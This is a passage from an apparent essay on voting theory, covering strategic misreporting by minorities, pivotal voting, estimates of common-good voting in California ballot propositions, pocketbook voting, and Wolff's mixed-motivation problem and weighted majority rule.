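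Suppose that 70% of residents are landlords. If rents would fall, 60% of landlords report a fall, so even if every tenant claims to expect a rise, the total share reporting a fall is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, which is above the cut-off. If rents would rise, 10% of landlords report a fall, so even if every tenant claims to expect a fall, the share is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 37%, which is below the cut-off. Neither lie works, although the tenants could win an ordinary majority vote, which is safe only when more than 72% of residents are landlords. With 60% landlords, the two shares are 36% and 46%, which are on the wrong sides of the cut-off, so either lie works.

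The procedure is safe when the majority is larger than

1/(1 + Δ)

where Δ is the gap between the two probabilities of expecting a rise, here 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The threshold is therefore two thirds.

### Why no better procedure exists

Deng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no procedure can do better. The proof shows how a minority can hide. Suppose hunches are right 75% of the time in either direction, so that Δ is again 0.5, and 60% of residents are landlords. Honest landlords who report expecting a rise make up 45% of the community if rents would rise and 15% if they would fall. The tenants all pretend to be landlords and choose between two plans:

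- One in eight of them claims to expect a rise. If rents would in fact rise, 45% + 5% = 50% of the community reports expecting a rise.
- Seven in eight of them claim to expect a rise. If rents would in fact fall, 15% + 35% = 50% of the community reports expecting a rise.

In both cases the reports look like those of a community of landlords, half of whom expect a rise. If the procedure accepts the tax on those reports, the tenants use the plan with seven in eight and get the tax when rents would fall. If it rejects the tax, they use the plan with one in eight and avoid the tax when rents would rise. They can do this whenever their share of the community, 1 − α, is at least αΔ, the gap they have to fill, or equivalently whenever α is at most 1/(1 + Δ).

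The theorem applies to procedures that treat everyone's reports alike and don't measure how strongly people feel. It also assumes that hunches are equally reliable in both directions. The original hunches are not, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them, though the tenants could make the average reports match in the same way.

A town that kept a register of landlords could avoid the theorem's result. It could confirm that landlords were the majority, count only their hunches about rents, and reach the informed majority decision with a landlord majority of any size. But it would be ignoring 40% of the available evidence because tenants held it, and few tenants would accept the vote as fair.

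Schoenebeck and Tao's procedure has a similar weakness. It requires the members to know roughly how many of their colleagues are firm supporters and opponents. Suppose nobody sees merit in a weak candidate, and only one member in six sees it in a strong one. If a third of the department are firm supporters, they can pose as open-minded, and half of them can claim to have been impressed. A weak candidate then gets favourable reports from a sixth of the department, about as many as a strong candidate would get if every member were open-minded. If the members don't know which kind of department they are in, no procedure that treats all reports alike can reliably tell the two cases apart.

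### When large elections get it right anyway

An older result, from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections with Private Information* (1997), seems to contradict all this. They studied two-candidate elections in which voters have different preferences and each has some imperfect private evidence about a fact that affects them all. In equilibrium almost all voters ignore their own evidence, yet in a large electorate the winner is the candidate who would have won if all the evidence had been public.

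Suppose a city votes on a tram line. Everyone likes the tram better if it would carry many passengers, but people who live beside the route want it even if it would run half empty, and people far away oppose it even if it would be full. Only people in between vote on their evidence. They might be 1% of an electorate of a million, or 10,000 people. If 90% of them vote for a tram that would be full and 40% for one that would be empty, the full tram gets 5,000 more votes. Chance variation in the total would typically be about 500 votes, so their evidence can decide the result if the rest of the city is almost evenly split.

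Pivotal reasoning produces that even split. Suppose the tram would win comfortably if it were going to be full and narrowly if it were going to be empty. A tie would then be far more likely if the tram were going to be empty, so mild supporters who imagine casting the deciding vote should worry that it would be, and some should switch sides. This pulls the vote towards 50%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that under any rule that requires a given percentage of the vote, a candidate gets very close to that percentage.

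The result breaks down if voters are unsure how preferences are distributed. If nobody knew to within one percentage point how many people wanted the tram regardless, 10,000 unpredictable votes could hide the 5,000 that depend on the facts. The theory also requires voters to find the cut-offs between the three groups, and Schoenebeck and Tao point out that the mathematics is too demanding for most people.

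### When good news for one side is bad news for the other

In the tram example, people disagree about how many passengers would make the line worth building, but they all find it more attractive the more passengers it would carry. A rise in rents, by contrast, makes the housing tax more attractive to landlords and less attractive to tenants. A large election can use voters' evidence even when they disagree a great deal, as long as the same fact moves them all in the same direction, but it may fail to if the fact moves them in opposite directions.

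Sourav Bhattacharya found such failures in large elections where each voter reasons individually, as did Jaehoon Kim and Mark Fey, who allowed people to abstain. According to Deng and colleagues, Bhattacharya identified exactly which distributions of preferences guarantee that the informed majority gets its way in every equilibrium where similar voters behave alike.

The housing tax shows how an election can fail without any organised tenants. Suppose that a rise and a fall are equally likely beforehand, that everyone has the same amount at stake, and that 60% of residents are landlords. Tenants vote on their hunches. Landlords who expect a fall reject the tax, and those who expect a rise accept it two times in three. The share voting to accept is then

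- 0.6 × 0.9 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% if rents would rise
- 0.6 × 0.4 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 0.6 = 40% if rents would fall

The tax fails whether rents would rise or fall, although most residents would want it if they knew that rents would rise. Yet no landlord has a reason to vote differently. A landlord is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely to have a hunch that rents would rise when they would rise as when they would fall. After a tiny adjustment to the two thirds, a tie is 2.25 times as likely when rents would fall as when they would rise. If a landlord with this hunch imagines casting the deciding vote, the two pieces of evidence cancel exactly, so accepting and rejecting the tax look equally good.

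The same community has another equilibrium, in which landlords who expect a rise accept about 92% of the time. The tax then gets 54% if rents would rise and 46% if they would fall, so the outcome is the one an informed majority would choose. The theory doesn't guarantee that voters will settle on this equilibrium. If the landlords could organise, they would abandon the bad equilibrium by agreeing to vote on their hunches. Organisation among landlords therefore helps the vote follow the facts, while organisation among tenants can prevent this.

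Ali, Mihm and Siga (2025), in *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking*, examine a related failure, in which voters don't know who would gain from a policy. They show that voters can become wary of the policy because other people support it, to the point where a majority votes against its own preferences and information. The condition for this is a form of "adverse correlation".

An example with three voters shows how other voters' support for a reform can be a warning. Suppose two of them would gain 1 unit each and the third would lose 1.5, and at first nobody knows who the loser would be. Each voter then has a 20% chance of privately learning whether they would gain or lose. A voter who learns nothing expects to gain ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1.5, or about 0.17, and would accept the reform if deciding alone.

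But suppose that the uninformed vote no, and consider one uninformed voter whose vote is pivotal. One of the others must have voted yes because they know they would gain, which leaves only one winner among the remaining two voters. The chance that the uninformed voter is the loser rises from 33% to 44%, and their expected result from the reform falls to a loss of about 0.11. The uninformed therefore all vote no, since that is their best choice. The reform passes only if both winners know that they would win, which has a probability of 4%, even though two of the three voters would always gain from it.

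Neither failure depends on selfishness. Suppose two public-spirited residents neither own property nor pay rent. One wants lower rents so that poorer families can stay in the town, and the other wants higher rents so that builders will put up more homes. Both have agent-neutral aims, and each could learn something from the other's hunch about how the tax would affect rents. But a forecast that is a reason for one of them to accept the tax should be a reason for the other to reject it.

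## California ballot propositions: do ordinary voters weigh the common good?

Suppose a ballot measure would raise property taxes to strengthen the levees that keep a river out of a town. Voters might think about whether stronger levees would protect the community, or about their own tax bill and flood risk. Nobody wants the town to flood, so the levees have a value that voters share, as well as costs and benefits that differ from person to person. *The Common Good and Voter Polarization* (Kendall and Matsusaka, 2025) uses this example to introduce a method for measuring how much weight real voters give to the shared value.

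They apply it to California, where citizens vote directly on laws. These votes show what people want more clearly than votes for candidates do, because a candidate offers a bundle of promises and may not keep them.

### A model with both readings inside it

Each option k, either the new measure or the status quo, has a position on a line from left to right. Each voter i has an ideal point θ_i on the same line, which Kendall and Matsusaka call the voter's ideology. The voter's utility from voting for k is

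u_i(k) = −(k − θ_i)² + w_i × V(k)

The first term is a loss that grows with the distance between the option and the voter's ideal point. V(k) is the common-good payoff, which is 0 or 1 and the same for everybody. The weight w_i is how much voter i cares about that payoff.

Voters don't know V(k). Before seeing any evidence, they think the measure has a 25% chance of being better for the common good than the status quo, a 25% chance of being worse, and a 50% chance of making no difference. Each voter then gets a signal that is correct with probability π and indicates each of the two wrong answers with probability (1 − π)/2. If π is 0.65, a voter with a favourable signal thinks the measure has a 55% chance of being better and a 15% chance of being worse, so its expected advantage is about 0.40.

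Suppose the status quo is at 0 and the levee measure, because it raises taxes, is at −1. Ann's ideal point is −0.4. She loses 0.16 from the status quo and 0.36 from the measure, so on ideology alone she would vote no. If her weight is 1, a favourable signal is worth 0.40 to her, more than the 0.20 difference, so she votes yes. Bill, at −0.25, loses 0.50 more from the measure than from the status quo, so he votes no even with a favourable signal. With a weight of 1, everyone between about −0.7 and −0.3 follows their signal, and everyone else votes on ideology.

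If the weight is zero, nobody follows the evidence and every vote reports the voter's position, as in the standard models of Congress. If the weight is very large, everybody follows the evidence, like Condorcet's voters or a panel of doctors. Because the model includes both extremes, the data can show where voters fall between them. The model is most similar to those that separated judgment from preference on the Supreme Court and at the Bank of England.

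### Two explanations for a landslide

Ideology is easier to estimate than evidence about the common good. If Democrats and Republicans regularly split on the same issues, their ideal points must differ. Evidence about the common good would make votes move together more than ideology predicts. If a water bond wins unusually many votes from both parties, perhaps voters in both had evidence that it would benefit everyone.

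An unusual proposal could produce the same votes as shared evidence in a measure's favour. Suppose that on a left–right scale the typical Democrat is at −0.31 and the typical Republican at 0.31, and that each voter's position also varies randomly from issue to issue with a standard normal distribution. If a left-leaning measure and the status quo are equally far from the centre, about 62% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans will support the measure. Suppose it actually gets 76% and 53%. The status quo may be so far to the right that the midpoint between the two options is at 0.39, which puts even the typical Republican slightly closer to the measure. Alternatively, the midpoint may be at 0 and every voter may have evidence for the measure that affects their vote as much as moving 0.39 to the left would. Both explanations fit the two percentages exactly.

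A landslide could occur because the midpoint between the proposal and the status quo is far from the centre of voters' preferences, or because voters agree about the common good. Kendall and Matsusaka distinguish these explanations by assuming that midpoints near the centre are more common than extreme ones. In their model, a randomly chosen voter proposes the new policy and the status quo is a separate random draw, so the midpoint is far from the centre only if both are on the same side. They attribute any landslides beyond the number expected from such midpoints to the common good.

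They accept that this assumption is untestable, but it doesn't seem to force the result. The estimated midpoints look much like those from a purely ideological model without the assumption, and one-sided votes don't automatically get a high common-good score.

### What 168 propositions show

Californians voted on 395 propositions between 1986 and 2020. Kendall and Matsusaka had survey data on 168 of them, covering subjects from taxes and insurance to same-sex marriage and the death penalty. The data contain 96,213 answers from 31,007 people about how they meant to vote, typically collected a week or two before the election. The 168 propositions were mostly the better-known ones, and campaigns spent about twice as much on them as on the others.

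Each person gave only about three answers, too few to estimate an individual's weight. The model therefore assumes that the weight depends on a person's age, education, income and race, and that ideology depends on these traits as well as party and county.

The study found that 74% of voters put statistically significant weight on the common good. The formula for the weight allows only positive values, and 74% is the share of voters whose estimated weight the data can distinguish from zero. It is therefore not a count of public-spirited voters, and the other 26% may also care about the common good. An earlier draft gave a range of 46 to 87%, according to its abstract in Election Law Blog's *New draft on SSRN by John G. Matsusaka and Chad Kendall*.

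Removing the common-good payoff would change the average voter's probability of supporting a measure by as much as moving that voter 63% of the way from the median Democrat to the median Republican. This is a shift of 0.39 on the ideological scale, enough to raise an undecided voter's chance of voting yes from 50% to 65%.

Kendall and Matsusaka also estimated what would happen if nobody cared about the common good. The result would change for 13% of propositions, and the share that pass would fall from 64% to 56%. The average gap between the parties' support for a measure would grow by 1.8 percentage points, or 8%. In a summary for ProMarket, they call the common-good part of voting "sizeable (but not dominant)".

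The model also estimates the probability that the common good was at stake in each proposition. The average is 47%, close to the 50% that the model assumes at the start, so the differences between kinds of measure are more informative. The probability was 22% higher for bond measures, which let the state borrow for projects such as schools and prisons, than for other propositions. The seven bonds for clean water averaged 79%. The probability was 8% lower for tax measures than for other propositions, and about 12% lower for propositions on which business groups spent at least $5 million. One would expect this pattern if the model were detecting shared benefits, but it rests on few propositions.

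Voters became much more polarised between 1986 and 2020. The distance between the median Democrat and the median Republican grew by 125%, mostly after 2010. The positions of moderate Democrats and Republicans overlapped in 1986 but no longer did by 2020. The recent change came mainly from Democrats moving left, whereas most studies of Congress have found that Republicans moved right. To compare years, Kendall and Matsusaka relied on issues that came up more than once, such as marijuana legalisation in 2010 and 2016. If voters had changed their minds only about the effects of legalisation, the model could still show a move to the left.

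### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Kendall and Matsusaka re-estimated the model under several other assumptions. In every version, a statistical test rejected the view that voters care only about ideology, but the size of the common-good effect varied widely.

| Version of the model | Average weight | Equivalent shift in ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Voters of the same party all get the same signal | 0.14 | 0.15 |
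| Economic issues only | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy depends on whether the voter had heard of the measure | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| Extreme proposals are more common | 1.20 | 0.37 |
| Citizens' initiatives only | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| Measures from the legislature only | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Proposers choose policies that can win | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The main model assumes that voters' signals are independent given the truth, like the errors of Condorcet's jurors. The second row instead assumes that everyone in a party gets the same signal, and the shift falls from 0.39 to 0.15. The main model fits the data better, but real voters' signals probably fall somewhere in between, since many voters hear the same endorsements and watch the same news. The true effect could therefore be well below 63% of the distance between the parties.

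The effect also halves in a version of the model where proposers adjust their policies to win. Sponsors who pay for a campaign presumably want to win, but this version also fits the data less well than the main one.

The link between the weight and voters' backgrounds is even less certain. In the main model, the weight is about 1.5 for white voters under 40 with no college education and incomes below $20,000, and about 0.17 for white voters with the same education who are 65 or over and have incomes above $60,000. Kendall and Matsusaka take this as a hint of altruism, because other research has found that younger people, poorer people and non-white people care more about people outside their own group. But when the model assumes that voters of the same party share a signal, the order reverses, with a weight of about 0.04 for the younger, poorer group and 0.16 for the older, richer one.

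### Moods, campaigns and private benefits

Anything that pushes most voters in the same direction on one issue could look like a common-good payoff, and an emotional advertisement might do this without giving anybody evidence. Kendall and Matsusaka tested whether campaigns explained their result with a survey question, available for 126 propositions, that asked people whether they had heard of the measure before the interview. A campaign can't have moved people who had never heard of the measure, so if campaigns explained the result, these people's votes should not have moved together. Their signals were at least as accurate as everybody else's.

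This is good evidence against the campaign explanation, but it does not rule out a shared mood or reaction to the wording. Someone who first hears of a measure from a pollster may still respond well to "clean water" or "schools", and people of both parties may be more willing to spend in good years. Some of these reactions would reflect real beliefs about what the state needs, and the model cannot separate them from the rest.

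Private benefits can also look like the common good. If every house in town were equally likely to flood, purely selfish voters would all want good levees, and their votes would move together as they learned how weak the old ones were. Kendall and Matsusaka say their method would detect a common-good component in this case. In an earlier version of *The Common Good and Voter Polarization* (2022), they explain that "common good" is only shorthand for a payoff that moves everyone's utility in the same direction.

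A positive weight is evidence that people's votes partly estimate a shared value, but not that their motives are agent-neutral. The high score for water bonds fits either an agent-neutral or an agent-centred motive, since everybody drinks water.

The ideological term does not measure self-interest either. *Ideology as Opinion* (McMurray 2017) argues that people on the left and right may simply hold different beliefs about which policies best serve the public. A voter who opposes the levee tax because she thinks high taxes make the whole state poorer is then estimating the common good, but the model would count her vote as ideology. Many of the propositions concerned issues in which most voters have little personal stake, such as the death penalty. Two people who disagree about it may both have agent-neutral aims, as the utilitarian and the egalitarian do in the town budget example.

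A better test of motive would look at people whose interests conflict with the common good. Suppose Cath lives on a hill. The levee would cost her $100 in tax and do nothing for her, but be worth $50 to each of 100,000 people below. If she votes for it because she thinks it would protect them, her aim is agent-neutral. Even if she cares about each stranger's dollar only a thousandth as much as her own, their combined gain is worth $5,000 to her. This is why McMurray argues that a large election can lead almost entirely selfish people to vote mostly on what they believe is good for the public. As an example of selfless voting, McMurray cites wealthy people who favour redistribution to the poor.

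The Californian surveys don't record who lives on a hill, and the model has no measure of what each person would gain or lose. Other researchers have measured personal stakes directly.

### Voters' own finances and the national economy

Since the late 1970s, surveys in many countries have found that people's votes for or against a government depend more on how they think the national economy is doing than on their own finances. Political scientists call voting on the national economy *sociotropic* and voting on one's own finances *pocketbook* voting. Jordahl's *An Economic Analysis of Voting in Sweden* used Swedish election studies from 1985 to 1994 and found that national conditions influenced individual votes only a little more than personal ones, a smaller difference than usual.

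Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017), in *Digging into the Pocketbook*, suspected that the surveys understated self-interest. People answer questions about their own finances carelessly, and random errors in the answers make the link with their votes look weaker than it is. Healy and colleagues matched a survey on Sweden's 2010 election to tax records of respondents' household incomes. With the survey answers alone, the national economy seemed to matter much more than personal finances, as usual. When they used only the part of each answer about personal finances that the tax records could predict, they found that personal finances mattered as much as the national economy.

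Supporters of the government also gave more positive answers than other people with the same income history, and this bias was about twice as large for the national economy as for personal finances. Some of the apparent effect of the national economy may therefore come from people who had already chosen a party and described the economy to match that choice.

The predictions may exaggerate the effect of personal finances, because they used the level of household income as well as the change in it, and richer Swedes lean towards the centre-right parties that were then in government. It is harder to explain away the finding that the income changes most closely related to people's votes were those in the government's first year, when it made a large cut in taxes on earnings.

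Sociotropic voting isn't necessarily public-spirited either. A selfish voter wants a competent government, and the national economy may be a better guide to its competence than the voter's own income, which depends on promotions, illness and luck. The vote is then an estimate of the government's competence.

People who vote on their own finances also have to make an estimate, because they must work out which changes the government caused. Dausgaard (2025), in *Is Pocketbook Voting Sensitive to Policy?*, used a yearly survey of about 40,000 British households from 2010 to 2019 and a computer model of the tax and benefit system to calculate how much of each household's change in income came directly from changes in policy. For the median household in a given year, the share was only 16%.

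A £1,000 rise in monthly income was associated with only a 0.15-point rise in support for the governing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Voters gave the government no more credit for gains that came from its own policies than for other gains. Dausgaard calculates that if people voted purely on whether their income had risen or fallen, in 42% of cases they would reward a government whose policies had cost them money or punish one whose policies had helped them. Even a purely self-interested vote can therefore be a poor report of whether a government has served the voter's interests.

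### When the stakes are large and easy to see

Self-interest is easier to see when a party makes a specific promise to a specific group. In 1994 Sweden's Social Democrats proposed large cuts in payments to parents of young children, and in 1998 they promised to increase them. Elinder, Jordahl and Poutvaara (2015), in *Promises, policies and pocketbook voting*, studied how these parents voted. According to the Swedish research institute IFN (2015), the comparison group was parents of children aged 6 to 11. The policies largely did not affect this group, and the parties had not treated it differently in other ways. Parents of children aged 0 to 4 responded markedly to the promises, but not to the later changes in policy.

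The difference between the two groups is hard to explain by general sympathy for families, since parents of seven-year-olds presumably share it. But the motive may not be selfish, because parents may want the money for their children's sake.

Housing is a test case where voters' ideology and interests conflict. Marble and Nall, in *Where Self-Interest Trumps Ideology*, point out that most research finding little self-interest was about national policies, whose costs are small and widely spread. They asked instead about building dense and affordable housing in people's own communities, which many owners fear will lower the value of their homes. According to the USC Bedrosian Center's summary of two of Nall's survey experiments, liberal homeowners were barely more likely than conservative ones to support dense housing. Messages about homeowners' own interests reduced support further, and messages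 about the benefits to low- and middle-income families did little to offset this.

Ideology still seems to matter among homeowners. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Liberals’ Views on Market-Rate Development are Affected by Homeownership and Ideology* (2021) describes a study by Michael Manville, which found that liberal homeowners were more likely than other homeowners to support building more market-rate homes. They were less likely to do so if it might require deregulation, which many people think of as a conservative policy. A liberal homeowner who opposes a new block of flats may therefore be protecting the value of their house, or may distrust deregulation for unrelated reasons.

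One explanation for public spirit in large elections is that a single vote hardly ever decides a statewide result, so people can vote for the levee with almost no effect on their own tax bill. Kendall and Matsusaka's model fits this idea, because its voters get their utility from how they vote and not from the result. But homeowners' interests still influenced their answers to a survey about housing, even though those answers had no effect on what anybody builds. The size and visibility of the personal stake probably matter more than the chance of deciding the result. A water bond costs each taxpayer a small amount spread over many years, whereas a homeowner can easily picture a block of flats next door.

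## An electorate with mixed motives: what a majority shows when some vote for themselves and others for everyone

One vote hardly ever decides an election, so it is puzzling that people vote. Suppose a country has 10 million people, the better candidate would be worth $100 more to each of them, and one vote has a one in 10 million chance of changing the winner. A voter's own expected gain is then a thousandth of a cent, which is too little to justify the walk to the polling station, but the expected gain to everyone together is $100.

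Self-interest therefore gives almost nobody a reason to vote. Someone who stood to gain $1 million from the result would still expect to gain only 10 cents by voting. The agent-neutral reason is much stronger. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal, put the chance of deciding an American presidential election at one in 100 million. With 200 million Americans, voting was worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting. Parfit rejected some philosophers' objection that a utilitarian should ignore such tiny chances, arguing that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

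In 2007 Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued that voting can be rational for people who care about others as well as themselves. As an electorate grows, each vote is less likely to matter but more people stand to gain, so a voter's social reason to vote stays about as strong while the selfish reason shrinks towards zero. If a vote's expected benefit to others is $100, a voter who values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of their own would count it as $10, perhaps enough to justify half an hour's trouble.

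Voting for the common good takes less altruism than turning out to do so. Cath on her hill could vote for the levee even if she valued a stranger's dollar at only a thousandth of her own, because the chance of deciding the result scales down her tax bill and her neighbours' benefits equally. But she has the trouble of going to the polling station whether or not her vote decides the result, and at that rate the $100 would be worth only 10 cents to her.

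### When one side is far ahead

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that the chance of deciding an election falls sharply as soon as one candidate has a lead. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) examines his best-known example, in which electing the better candidate is worth $33 billion to the public, 122 million people vote, and each has a 50.5% chance of voting for that candidate. The expected benefit of one more vote is then about $5 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. If each voter's chance is exactly 50%, the benefit is more than $1 million.

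Barnett blames the model, which treats the voters as independent tosses of a coin whose bias is known exactly. With 122 million tosses, the result would typically stray from 50.5% by less than 0.005 percentage points, so a tie is about 110 typical deviations away. Real forecasts are far less precise. Barnett's own argument assumes only that the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half of the vote as any particular smaller share, and that a favourite who fails to win a majority comes within ten points of the other candidate at least half the time. In US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, 11 of the 12 favourites who lost did so by less than ten points.

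Suppose the underdog has a 10% chance of winning in an electorate of 10 million. There is then at least a 5% chance that the favourite gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 500,000 possible results, and a tie is at least as likely as any other, so its probability is at least 5% divided by 500,000, or one in 10 million. More generally, it is at least

10u/N

where u is the underdog's chance of winning and N is the number of voters. Breaking a tie secures only half of the difference between the candidates, because a coin toss would have picked the better one half the time. With $100 at stake for each person, the minimum values are:

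| Underdog's chance of winning | Minimum expected benefit of a vote to everyone |
|---|---|
| 50% | $250 |
| 10% | $50 |
| 1% | $5 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 |

The minimum chance that one vote is decisive falls in proportion to the underdog's chance of winning, so a small lead lowers it only slightly. Toby Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* derives a lower minimum, 2u/N, where u is the underdog's chance and N is the number of voters, by assuming little more than that the forecast has a single peak. Ord adds that in 1985 control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had almost 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in one district.

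Brennan is still right about many voters in two-stage elections. As Ord notes, if California came down to one vote, the Republicans would very probably have won the rest of the country easily, so California's result would not matter. 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* (2020) puts the chance of swinging a national election at between one in a million and one in 10 million, but only for voters in competitive districts. In GISME's *Your Vote Almost Certainly Won’t Matter*, Brennan treats one in 10 million as the most optimistic estimate for swing states, and advises people to work on election day and give their pay to charity.

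The $100 is also open to doubt. *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2020) objects that effective altruists, who normally measure how much good a donation does, often guess how much better one candidate is. Mistakes about which candidate is better also reduce the value of a vote. If a voter has a 60% chance of picking the better candidate, and a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, the $50 in the table falls to $10.

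People who vote only for their own benefit may do harm on average, because the candidate who suits them may be worse for everyone else. If everyone acted on this reasoning, such people would stay at home and every vote would be an estimate of the common good. In practice, people also vote out of habit or duty, and some of them vote for their own interests.

### Wolff's example

Wolff (1994), in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem*, asked what a majority shows when some people vote for their own interests and others for the common good. In his example, option A would serve 40% of the voters and option B the other 60%. In both groups, 20% believe that A is better for the common good and 80% believe that B is. The voters A would serve all vote for their own interests, while the voters B would serve all vote for what they believe is the common good.

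| Option that serves the voter | Option the voter thinks best for everyone | Share of voters | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 8% | A |
| A | B | 32% | A |
| B | A | 12% | A |
| B | B | 48% | B |

A wins by 52% to 48%, although it is in the interest of only a minority and only a fifth of the voters think it best for everyone. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* reports Wolff's conclusion that we can't count on a democratic vote to reveal either the majority interest or the common good.

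Bovens (2006), in *The doctrinal paradox and the mixed-motivation problem*, discusses the example together with a puzzle about courts. A majority of judges may accept each premise needed to find a defendant liable, while a majority also finds the defendant not liable, because different judges reject different premises. Similarly, most of Wolff's voters would say that B is better for them, and most would say that B is better for everyone, but most vote for A.

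### Why neither motive causes the problem alone

If all of Wolff's voters followed their own interests, B would win by 60% to 40%, and the count would show which option served more people. If they all voted for what they thought best for everyone, B would win by 80% to 20%. That result would show which option most voters judged best, and if their judgments were independent and better than chance, it would be strong evidence that they were right.

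The self-interested electorate can also survive a good deal of error. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, restates an extension of Condorcet's jury theorem that Miller first published in 1986. It drops the assumption that one option is correct for everybody. The correct vote for each person is the one they would cast if they were fully informed, and competence is the probability of casting it. If a fraction M of the voters, more than half, have interests on one side, and everyone has competence p, that side can expect a share of the vote equal to

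pM + (1 − p)(1 − M)

With M at 60% and p at 0.7, this is 54%. Mistakes shrink the majority because more people vote mistakenly in the larger group than in the smaller one, but they don't reverse it. As long as p is above one half, the majority's interest becomes almost certain to win as the electorate grows.

When the two groups differ in competence, the majority can expect to win only if

M/(1 − M) > (minority's competence − ½)/(majority's competence − ½)

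Miller's condition also explains Wolff's result. The people A would serve are perfectly competent at voting for their own interests, because they all vote for A. Only 80% of the people B would serve vote for B, because the others think A is best for everyone. The left side of the condition is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is less than the right side, 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67, so the minority wins.

### Which mixtures mislead

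If A would serve a share m of the voters, and a share q of the public-minded group believes in A, then A gets

m + (1 − m)q

With m at 40%, A wins if q is above about 17%. With m at 20%, q has to be above 37.5%. Small minorities can win this way only if the public-minded majority is badly mistaken or badly divided.

The result also depends on which people are selfish. Suppose the same fraction s of both groups vote for themselves, and everyone else votes for the common good. In Wolff's example, A's share of the vote then ranges from 20% when s is 0 to 40% when s is 1, so A always loses. The majority vote is misleading only when the people who would benefit from A are much more selfish than the rest. Even if they all vote for themselves, A loses when more than a sixth of the other group do too. If everyone in the other group votes for the common good, A wins only if about 94% or more of its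 beneficiaries vote for themselves.

Wolff also assumes that people's beliefs about the common good have nothing to do with their interests. People often believe that what suits them is good for everyone, and in this example that bias would help the majority. If only 5% of the people B would serve thought A was best for everyone, A would get 43% of the vote and lose.

The result is even harder to interpret when majority interest and majority judgment differ. Suppose B would be better for 60% of voters, but 55% of those voters and 55% of the rest think A is best for everyone. B wins if all voters are selfish, and A wins if all are public-minded. If the same share of each group is selfish, A wins when that share is below one third. Someone who sees only the result can't tell whether it reflects the majority's interest or its judgment without knowing how many voters are public-minded. The Californian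 evidence gives only a rough idea of that number.

### Is the mixture to blame, or the mistakes?

Keith Graham replied to Wolff in the same journal in 1996. Berndt Rasmussen's *Democracy and the Common Good* (2013) argues that the voters' mistakes cause the problem and their mixed motives are irrelevant, and it cites Graham for a similar analysis. In Wolff's example, a fifth of the people whom B would serve are wrong about the common good, if that means the majority interest. Berndt Rasmussen gets the same result in a case where everyone is selfish. A would again serve 40% and B 60%, but a fifth of the people whom B would serve wrongly think that A would be better for them, so A again gets 52%.

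The problem arises only if some voters make mistakes, but their motives matter too. If all the public-minded voters in Wolff's example judged correctly, B would win by 60% to 40%. In the selfish version, only the larger group makes mistakes. If a fifth of each group mistook their own interests, B would win by 56% to 44%, because the smaller group's mistakes would partly cancel the larger group's. Wolff spreads the mistakes evenly over the electorate, but they don't cancel, because the people whom A would serve ignore their beliefs about the common good when they vote. Only the larger group's mistakes therefore affect the result.

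### Votes in proportion to stakes

Berndt Rasmussen's larger aim is to defend the *weighted majority rule*, which gives people votes in proportion to their stakes and under which the drain on the private road would have been mended. In another example, a pub's customers vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to charge for entry and whether to allow smoking. One third of them badly want football, another third hate entrance fees and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question the other two thirds mildly prefer the opposite, so the majority votes for golf, an entrance fee and smoking, and nobody comes.

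If each customer has 5 votes on the question that matters most to them and 1 on each of the others, every faction wins its own question by 5 to 2. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's argument for such weights assumes that everyone votes in their own interest. Berndt Rasmussen extends it to mixed electorates by changing one voter at a time:

1. Suppose everyone votes for themselves and the rule picks x, which is best overall.
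2. One voter now decides to vote for the common good, and therefore for x. If x was also in that voter's own interest, nothing changes. If it wasn't, the votes move from y to x and x wins by more.
3. The same is true of the second voter who changes, and the third, until everyone votes for the common good.

The rule therefore picks x whatever the mix of motives. The proof requires that the weights match people's real stakes, that everybody votes for either their own interest or the common good, and that nobody is mistaken about which option serves the one they are voting for.

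A voter with some other aim can spoil the result, even out of kindness. Suppose the household with the flooding cellar has its 9 votes and its neighbours have 1 each. If the owner ignores the cellar and votes for what the others want, the surface wins by 11 to 0 and the group loses 7 units of benefit. An owner who counted everyone's interests, including the cellar, would have voted for the drain. Favouring a family or a region can have the same effect. Suppose that A would serve 45 of 100 voters with equal stakes and B the other 55. If 6 of the 55 vote for A because their parents are among the 45, A wins by 51 to 49. The parents have already voted, so their interests are counted twice, much as in the example of the friends choosing a restaurant.

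Berndt Rasmussen uses versions of the jury theorem to show that, when stakes are equal, a large electorate will almost certainly choose the better option if its members' average probability of voting for it is slightly above one half. Selfish members of the minority have a probability of 0, because they always vote the other way. In Wolff's example the average for B, the better option, is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so we should expect B to lose. This average is B's expected share of the vote, so the theorem adds only that chance will almost certainly not change the result when many people vote independently.

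Unequal weights make it harder for votes to be independent, because all of one person's votes go the same way. If one of five voters has five votes and the others have one each, that person decides alone. Weights based on stakes suit ballots that report interests but not ballots that estimate the common good. A mixed electorate casts both kinds, and whoever counts the votes can't weight them differently without knowing which ballots are which.

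### Do real elections meet the conditions?

Most elections give everyone one vote, and this can work even when stakes are somewhat unequal. If everyone votes for their own interests, the majority's choice has the greater total benefit unless the minority's average stake is more than M/(1 − M) times the majority's, where M is the majority's share of the vote. That threshold is 1.5 for a 60–40 split but only about 1.08 for 52–48, so a narrow majority is weak evidence about total benefit.

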